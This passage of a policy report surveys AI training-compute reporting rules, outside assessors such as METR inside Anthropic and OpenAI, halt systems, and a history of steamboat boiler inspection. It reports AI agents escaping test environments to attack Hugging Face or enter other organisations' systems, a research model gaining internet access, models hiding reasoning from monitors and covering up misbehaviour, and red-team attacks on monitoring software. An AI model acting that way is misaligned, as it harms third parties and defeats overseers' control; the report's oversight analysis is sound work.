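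The requests followed several security incidents. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests.

More than 30 companies received requests, but most concerned copyright. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, and that others did not receive them because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. The questions covered protection of models against theft, access for outside evaluators, how developers used outside safety advice, and monitoring after release. She did not mention any questions about training compute or cluster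 logs.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It was also building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The first requests therefore show that the Commission is willing to ask for information, but not yet how well it can check the answers.

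### American rules, past and present

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, dealt more directly with hardware. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from two groups of companies. One group, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, had to disclose their current and planned training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.

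The other group was companies with very large computing clusters, whether or not they developed models. They had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. With such a register, officials would have known where to look for undeclared runs.

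In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to include activities planned for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. On 20 January 2025, before the bureau had completed the rule, President Trump rescinded the executive order that required the reports. The order had used the Defense Production Act only to require reports, although the Act also allowed officials to inspect records and premises and made refusal a crime.

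States have since filled part of the gap. California passed the first frontier safety law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

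This is an advantage over rules that begin at release, although the summaries describe risks and need not include a compute figure. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would be small compared with the cost of a frontier run.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and made cluster operators collect information about customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower law a year later. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the California model, but it shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and raises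 the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

### China's training-data records

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. They exclude research not offered to that public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

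The measures let officials inspect companies. During an inspection, a company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling the data, and how its algorithm works, and must provide technical help. A 2024 technical standard added a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable. These requirements are mainly meant to control content. The records could help an inspector check a training transcript, but not find an undeclared run or establish its size.

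### Power records kept for other reasons

Environmental law already requires some data centres to measure their electricity use. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, a site with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report its energy and water use every year. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, a 500-kilowatt site could run roughly 390 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so any EU site that could complete a training run of that size in a few months would be above the reporting threshold.

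The proposed American Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 has a threshold 100 times higher, at 50 megawatts. A site just below that could power about 36,000 H100s if each needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 81 days, and the site would not have to report anything. Above either threshold, yearly totals would help a regulator list large sites and check whether a developer's declared energy use was plausible, but they would not show the rapid changes in power that distinguish training from inference.

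### The duties side by side

| Law | Trigger | What the company measures or keeps | Who receives it, and when | Power to inspect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Compute, training time, energy use, risk assessments | Commission: notification within two weeks, documentation on request | Model tests; entry to EU premises for some AI systems | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
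| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ per second | Training plans, security, test results, cluster location and size | Commerce Department: quarterly under the proposed rule | In the underlying statute, but the order did not use it | Criminal penalties in the underlying statute |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | Public; state emergency office, with incidents due in 15 days | No routine inspection; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
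| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Safety framework, incident reports | Public; state oversight office, with incidents due in 72 hours | No routine inspection; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's interim measures (in force) | Generative AI services offered to the public | Training-data sources, labelling rules, details of algorithms | Authorities: filing, and explanations during checks | Supervisory checks of services | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |
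| EU Energy Efficiency Directive (in force) | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy and water use | European database, yearly | Set by member states | Set by member states |
| US environmental impacts bill (proposed) | AI data centre above 50 megawatts | Energy, water and pollution | Environmental Protection Agency, yearly | The agency's existing powers over sources of pollution | Only for reports six months late; no amount named |

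### Burden, trade secrets and staffing

Developers and their allies object that reporting takes engineers away from other work and that overlapping laws add to the burden. A single incident could start a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York, in addition to the EU's procedure. The requirements to record and report compute are fairly light, however. The European guidelines let developers choose their method and report approximate figures, and companies already keep scheduling records to run their clusters. The Commission has also promised special consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. The objection is stronger against the wider documentation requirements, and it would be much stronger against a requirement to install new instruments.

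Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a regulator with access to source code or weights would hold a developer's most valuable property. The AI Act requires officials to keep information confidential and, when they request it, to specify what they need and why. California lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they explain the omission and keep the full version for five years. These rules do not stop hackers, so if the Commission tests models in its own secure environments, those environments will need protection as strong as the developers' own.

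Critics in Europe worry more that the regulator is too weak. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a study by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

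The Commission can draw on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Article 75a also allows the AI Office to recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. Panel members and whistleblowers can tell officials where to look, but someone still has to examine the evidence. Examining it would take far more staff if developers had to submit detailed cluster logs instead of a two-figure estimate.

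Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that regulators should make the most of limited staff by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, and should not wait for a major incident. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

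## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Several developers have gone further than the law requires and given private organisations access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. These arrangements are the closest anyone has come to inspecting a frontier developer, although they cover documents, models and people rather than instruments on the hardware. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has the most experience with them. It accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies.

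### Terms of access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk-assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

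Without information about the model's architecture, METR's team probably couldn't use the parameter method of counting compute, so it might have to rely on hardware records alone to check the size of a training run.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. These terms followed a dispute in which, CNA reported, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But the same information may be both a trade secret and important evidence about a model's risks.

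OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining models) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. A delay matters much more when the question is whether a training run should continue than when the report concerns a model already on sale.

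Anthropic compared METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people at a frontier developer would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still preferred the arrangement to none.

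### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

METR's most detailed investigation of a developer was separate from the October arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees.

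*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the records it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, code statistics and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

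The records covered three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. At least one of those runs, and probably two, ended during METR's eleven-week investigation. At that pace, a company could train and replace several generations of models between annual inspections.

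METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reported that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

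METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is awkward for mandates based on compute. If so, a regulator with perfect records of Anthropic's training runs would have seen compute growing no faster than before, while the company's rate of progress roughly doubled. The regulator could still have used the records to decide which company to visit, but it would have needed test results from unreleased models, and probably conversations with the people who built them, to see the doubling.

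### Redactions, and the company's own risk report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The project's terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this in its opening lines and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know where the gaps are, though they still have to take many of the findings on trust.

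Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. This is a good argument against publication but a much weaker one against showing the full report to a regulator in confidence, and thezvi endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

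Redactions had mattered less in a pilot earlier in the year, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The subject may explain the difference, since competitors would probably gain more from learning how Anthropic had sped up its research than from learning about the risks assessed in the pilot.

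METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

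The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

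METR's (2026) review of the February risk report had found smaller faults. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared after the report, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate. A regulator would expect mistakes and optimistic wording like these from a mostly cooperative company, and METR found them by reading documents, without any sensors.

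### Testing a model during training

Compute records describe the work that went into a model, while behavioural tests measure what the model does. To test a model during training, a team runs a checkpoint on a fixed set of tasks and scores the results, then repeats the tests on later checkpoints to see how the model is changing. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software. Others check whether the model deceives its users or evades oversight when given the opportunity. Testers may also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

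OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders tested the model for hacking, laboratory planning, deception, evasion of oversight and the ability to work alone for long periods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment that looked for deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with its pre-release checkpoints and other OpenAI models. Apollo has also called for third-party assessments of training runs.

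Unlike a test of the finished model, a series of checkpoints can show roughly when a behaviour appeared, and so which stage of training may have caused it. An outside assessor normally has to trust the developer about where in the run each checkpoint came from, but the hashes and partial re-running in Shavit's design would let the assessor check this.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Developers therefore also need to know how easily a model could evade their monitoring software. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked such software from inside the company, both of which found new vulnerabilities. One METR employee tested Anthropic's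 monitors in March 2026, and another tested OpenAI's in October with an employee of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The exercises served much the same purpose as testing a power sensor with known training runs, and a mandate that accepted software logs as evidence could require them.

METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended that companies treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical. A log of a training run may therefore need protection from the model as well as from dishonest staff.

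### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the measures that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases (structured safety documentation).

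The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop and resume frontier training. The main direct cost is idle hardware. At two dollars per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million, although a developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. Delay in a competitive market might cost more.

A 35-second delay is negligible for limiting the size of a run, because a cluster performing 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would add 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, or about 0.001% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The delay is long if a model is attacking another computer, since software can send thousands of commands before it ends. The figure also excludes the time someone takes to notice a problem and give the order.

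The system stops a model's output. In reinforcement learning, this should also stop the learning, because the model would produce no new attempts to score. Pre-training does not depend on generated answers, so halting it would presumably require a different control, such as cancelling the job in the cluster's scheduling software.

Before relying on a halt system, a regulator would need evidence that it works. It could order a drill at an unannounced time and use a tamper-evident log to compare the time of the order with the time of the last output. Confirming a long pause should be easier than measuring a run, because the regulator only has to establish that no large-scale training is happening. A site power meter might be enough for that if Kimpson and colleagues' simulated results hold at real sites and the operator does not smooth its power draw. Neither the log nor the meter would show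 whether the developer had moved the work to another site.

### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated these arrangements separately, but both have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) The other signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

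The accord relies on a safety team inside each company, an outside auditor, minimum standards for internal controls, and a White House task force that has set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. Each company and its auditor may have to agree in their first contract on what the auditor will check. The accord could still improve on separate agreements if the standards make audits comparable between companies. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would not face a fine under it, but would risk embarrassment and perhaps political displeasure.

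### What a company's consent leaves out

Outside assessors who work by invitation see only the companies that invite them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments, but no Chinese developer. Companies that expect a good result have more reason to take part, so their results are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Developers also choose their assessors, so an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR refuses payment, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because METR still needs access to do its work.

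A limited scope weakens reassuring findings more than critical ones. METR's criticism of the August risk report would stand even if Anthropic had withheld other documents. METR's finding that nothing was likely to block further acceleration over the next 12 months is less secure, because METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. The few items that Anthropic withheld might have changed it again.

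Most of the data reached METR through Anthropic, where two researchers spent substantial time collecting figures, analysing them and giving feedback. There is no sign that they misled METR, but METR had no independent measurements that would have exposed a consistent set of false records. Hardware logs that the company could not rewrite would fill part of this gap for training compute, but they would do little to verify staff surveys.

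The work took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, which is less than Krell's criticism might suggest. At that rate, a regulator could study the same question at five developers every year with about three full-time staff. But this study covered one question, at a company that volunteered its own experts' time, and a general inspection would take far more staff. Outside assessors also become targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information.

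A company can also narrow or withdraw its invitation. In both of its reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. The arrangement is still untested when an assessor wants to stop a valuable training run and the company disagrees. A legal right of entry would matter most then, because the company could not end the inspection by cancelling an agreement. In ordinary times, however, compulsion might make companies and their employees less open. Employees who now talk freely to METR might bring a lawyer to an interview with a regulator, and a company that gave METR more data than METR had expected might give an inspector only what the law required.

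## Steamboat boilers: the first federal inspection law and what it achieved

In 1838, after more than twenty years of boiler explosions, Congress passed the first federal safety law in the United States, which required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected. The law had no detectable effect on the rate of explosions, but the rate fell sharply after Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852. Historians can count the explosions before and after each law, but no comparable measurements exist yet for AI regulation.

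### Why boilers burst

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the typical boiler on the Mississippi and Ohio as a wrought-iron cylinder 32 feet long and 42 inches across, riveted together from quarter-inch plates. A boat had up to seven of them. Hot gas from the fire passed through two large pipes inside the cylinder, called flues, and heated the water around them. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is

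**stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness**

Steam at 110 pounds per square inch put a stress of about 9,200 pounds per square inch on the boiler iron, and steam at 200 pounds raised the stress to 16,800. Corrosion that halved the thickness of a plate would double the stress there. Poor iron added to the danger, and some manufacturers stamped false quality marks on their plates.

Iron also weakens when very hot, so the water level mattered as much as the pressure. If the water fell below the top of the flues, the bare metal could become red hot and give way. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that a steamboat boiler typically had only one inch of water above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The pumps that refilled the boilers ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fires burning to save time.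 Most explosions therefore happened at or near a dock. Passengers crowding to one side could also tilt the boat, which drained water from the higher boilers into the lower ones.

Engineers sometimes held the safety valve shut to get extra force, because a boat that lost power in a fast current could hit the bank or another boat. Bernhardt found that working pressures rose from 50–125 pounds per square inch in early high-pressure engines to more than 200 by the mid-1850s.

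An engineer had few ways of knowing what was happening inside the boiler. To find the water level, he opened small taps at different heights and watched whether water or steam came out, but foaming water could make the level seem higher than it was. Floats used to measure the level jammed in muddy river water. Glass tubes that showed the level continuously became practical only around 1850, when makers developed a glass that steam did not cloud. The safety valve opened when the pressure overcame a weight, so it gave no warning as the pressure approached the limit. American inventors received about 30 patents for steam gauges, which measured the pressure, between 1850 and 1860, and almost none before.

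### Government research and the Act of 1838

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed dozens of people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate boiler explosions. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work. His team watched water boil inside a small boiler fitted with a glass window and blew up test boilers in a quarry.

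The experiments disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst under a gradual rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure. But water that touched red-hot metal could raise the pressure. Walter Johnson, the team's chemist, plunged hot iron into water and found that nine pounds of red-hot iron produced about a pound of steam. He calculated that when a tilted boat righted itself and water ran back over the hot flues, the pressure could reach 906 pounds per square inch.

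The institute published its results in 1836, and they influenced the law that Congress passed two years later, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The results had much less effect on practice on the rivers. The report appeared in the institute's journal and in only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted the institute's at length, and Langlois and colleagues treat that year as a turning point in public understanding of boilers.

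The Act of 1838 required boiler inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was a five-dollar fee from the owner for each inspection. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent. Even a careful visual inspection was of little use without a pressure test. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, adds that judges struggled to find inspectors who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in building them. The Act also made an explosion prima facie evidence of the owner's negligence, but victims brought few lawsuits, partly because many owners had little money to pay damages.

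### The Act of 1852, and repairs in 1871

The U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers in August 1852. The new Act named 25 districts and gave each an inspector of hulls and an inspector of boilers. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, each paid $1,500 a year, who met at least once a year to agree on common rules. The local inspectors could visit boats between annual inspections, order repairs and summon witnesses.

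The inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by pumping it full of water to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without exploding. The Act set the maximum working pressure for a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron at 110 pounds per square inch, which meant a test at 165. Inspectors had to rate other boilers by their strength relative to this standard. By the stress formula, a 48-inch boiler of the same iron could work at only about 96 pounds.

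Each boiler also needed safety valves, a water gauge, a steam gauge, and a water supply that worked when the boat was stationary. Inspectors could lock one safety valve so that the crew could not touch it. Manufacturers had to stamp each plate with their name, the quality of the iron, and the place they made it. Engineers needed a yearly licence, which they could lose for negligence or hiding defects from inspectors. Anyone who tampered with a safety valve or warning device risked a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison. The engineer could be fined if the water fell to less than three inches above the flues, even if nothing exploded, unless the cause was an unavoidable accident.

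Enforcement was uneven. Bernhardt found that boats usually ran at pressures of 175 to 200 pounds and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170, which was still more than the pressure at which inspectors tested a standard boiler. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people aboard. Lindsey blames corruption and fragmented enforcement more than gaps in the rules. The Act of 1871 therefore put inspection under a central authority, set uniform qualifications for inspectors, updated the boiler standards and extended licensing to captains and chief mates. The Coast Guard later took over these duties.

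### The Evans safety guard

One clause in the Act of 1852 led to a dispute that lasted about a decade. It required fusible alloy, a mixture of metals that melts at a chosen, fairly low temperature, on the flues of high-pressure boilers. France had required plates of such alloy on factory boilers since 1823. Each plate covered a hole and melted if the boiler overheated, letting the steam out. On a boat this could itself be dangerous, because the engine had no power until the boiler cooled and the crew fitted a new plate.

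Bache still preferred the alloy to the safety valve because the alloy responded to heat, which he considered the root cause of explosions. He also feared that opening a safety valve on an overheated boiler could make the water foam up over the hot metal. In 1831 he combined the two in a design that let the captain save some of the steam after the alloy melted.

Cadwallader Evans, whose father Oliver had pioneered the high-pressure engine, published a better solution in 1832. He put the alloy in the bottom of a closed cup inside the boiler and stood a rod on it. When the alloy melted, the rod sank and opened a small valve, and the escaping steam sounded an alarm. The alloy stayed in the cup and hardened again within minutes, so the engineer could reuse it. Evans kept refining the device until 1850, when he completed a version that responded to the temperature of the flue.

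The guard had supporters on the rivers as well as in Philadelphia. Captain Thomas Haldeman saw the *Knoxville* explode beside a New Orleans wharf in December 1850, on the same day its engineer had declined to buy Evans's pamphlet on explosions. Haldeman urged the government to make the guard compulsory and said he would stand over any set of boilers fitted with one.

The Act of 1852 required the alloy but did not name Evans's guard. The Treasury Department, which ran the inspection service, came to interpret the clause as requiring the guard because Evans's device used the alloy in the way the Franklin Institute had recommended. This gave Evans a government-backed monopoly. By 1855 the department had put guards on hundreds of steamboats.

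Working engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They complained that the alloy was defective and that the device took away their control of their machinery, including the sudden bursts of power they used to get out of trouble. They also resented inventors who sought monopolies. Treasury officials saw the loss of control as the guard's main advantage, since it protected passengers from careless or incompetent engineers.

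The dispute about the alloy was hard to settle because Evans, who died in 1854, kept his manufacturing process secret. The department paid for investigations of the alloy's weaknesses, employed the chemist James Booth to make its own version, and even tried to steal Evans's trade secrets. In 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer in federal court for interfering with a guard, as a warning to others. But many inspectors were former steamboat engineers, and by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly abandoned the guard.

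The engineers' complaints alone would not prove that the guard was faulty, because they had an obvious motive to discredit anything that limited their pressure. But Bernhardt also concludes that it apparently did not work well, and the department would probably not have spent so much on chemists if the alloy had been reliable. The threat of prison for tampering could not make up for the inspectors' own distrust of the guard. A regulator that required sensors on AI hardware could face similar resistance if it approved one supplier's secret design before testing it under working conditions. Tests with known training runs, like Kimpson's, might settle such arguments because operators and inspectors could both see whether the same sensor worked.

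### Explosions before and after the laws

River traffic grew more than fiftyfold between 1825 and 1860, so a count of explosions alone would be misleading. Langlois and colleagues combined corrected records of explosions and deaths on the western rivers with estimates of passenger and crew travel in person-miles (one person-mile is one person travelling one mile). The table groups their yearly figures, with the counts calculated from their rates and traffic estimates.

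| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1833–1837 | 45 | 437 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–1843 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–1852 | 69 | 899 | 8.1 | 106 |
| 1853–1857 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–1860 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer long before the inspectors had real powers. Between the late 1820s and 1848–1852, the explosion rate fell by almost 80%. Boatbuilders learned from experience, and many boats gained a separate pump, called the "doctor", that could feed the boilers when the main engine was stopped. Ownership also became more concentrated, which probably gave owners more reason to train and supervise their crews.

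A simple before-and-after comparison of the rates in the table can mislead about the Act of 1838. The explosion rate more than halved between the five years before the Act and the five years after it, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the Act once they allowed for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and the crowding of the boats. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate influence of several factors.

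After the Act of 1852, by contrast, explosions were about 65% less frequent than the other factors would predict. The regression used the logarithm of the explosion rate, and the coefficient for the years from 1853 was −1.05 (e⁻¹·⁰⁵ is about 0.35). For deaths the coefficient was −1.76, a fall of about 83%. Moving the assumed date of the change back to 1848 or 1850 made the effect no longer significant.

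They also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate how many explosions would have happened without the new law. Their projected rates, multiplied by each year's traffic, give about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below in 1860, so the law may have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

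The study also tested whether the relationships between the explosion rate and the other factors changed after 1852. It reports a test value of 5.31, but its own figures give about 3.9. Both values exceed the cut-off of 2.71, so the conclusion that the relationships changed stands, though it relies on only nine years of data from the later period.

### What the figures cannot separate

The Act introduced pressure tests, gauges, licences, stamped iron and fusible alloy together, so we cannot tell from yearly totals which of them prevented explosions. Langlois and colleagues give most credit to the pressure test, which is plausible, but they did not test this in their regression. The first and largest improvement came in 1853, when explosions fell to 5 from 16 the year before. The safety guard probably contributed little to that drop, because officials had only begun to promote it. The pressure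 limit is also an unlikely explanation if boats continued to run at 175 pounds or more.

Other changes happened at almost the same time. The doctor pump, the glass gauge and stronger boiler ends all came into wide use shortly before 1852, and the Patent Office circulated its report in 1849. Steamers that carried no passengers remained under the old inspection system for many years, so comparing them with passenger steamers might help to separate the causes, but the study does not include that comparison.

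Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their regression doesn't measure research, so this is their interpretation of the long decline, not an estimate. The Franklin Institute's findings also reached few people on the rivers before 1849, and most of the decline had happened by then. Research and regulation were also hard to separate, because the 1852 law required devices that the research had helped to develop.

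The researchers have not been entirely consistent about the law's effect. According to Bernhardt, Denault's 1993 dissertation found no proof that the inspection service had reduced deaths. The joint study, which used the dissertation's data, found a large and statistically significant reduction a year later. The safest conclusion is that boilers became much less likely to explode from 1853, and that the new law is the most likely cause.

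### Two readings for AI policy

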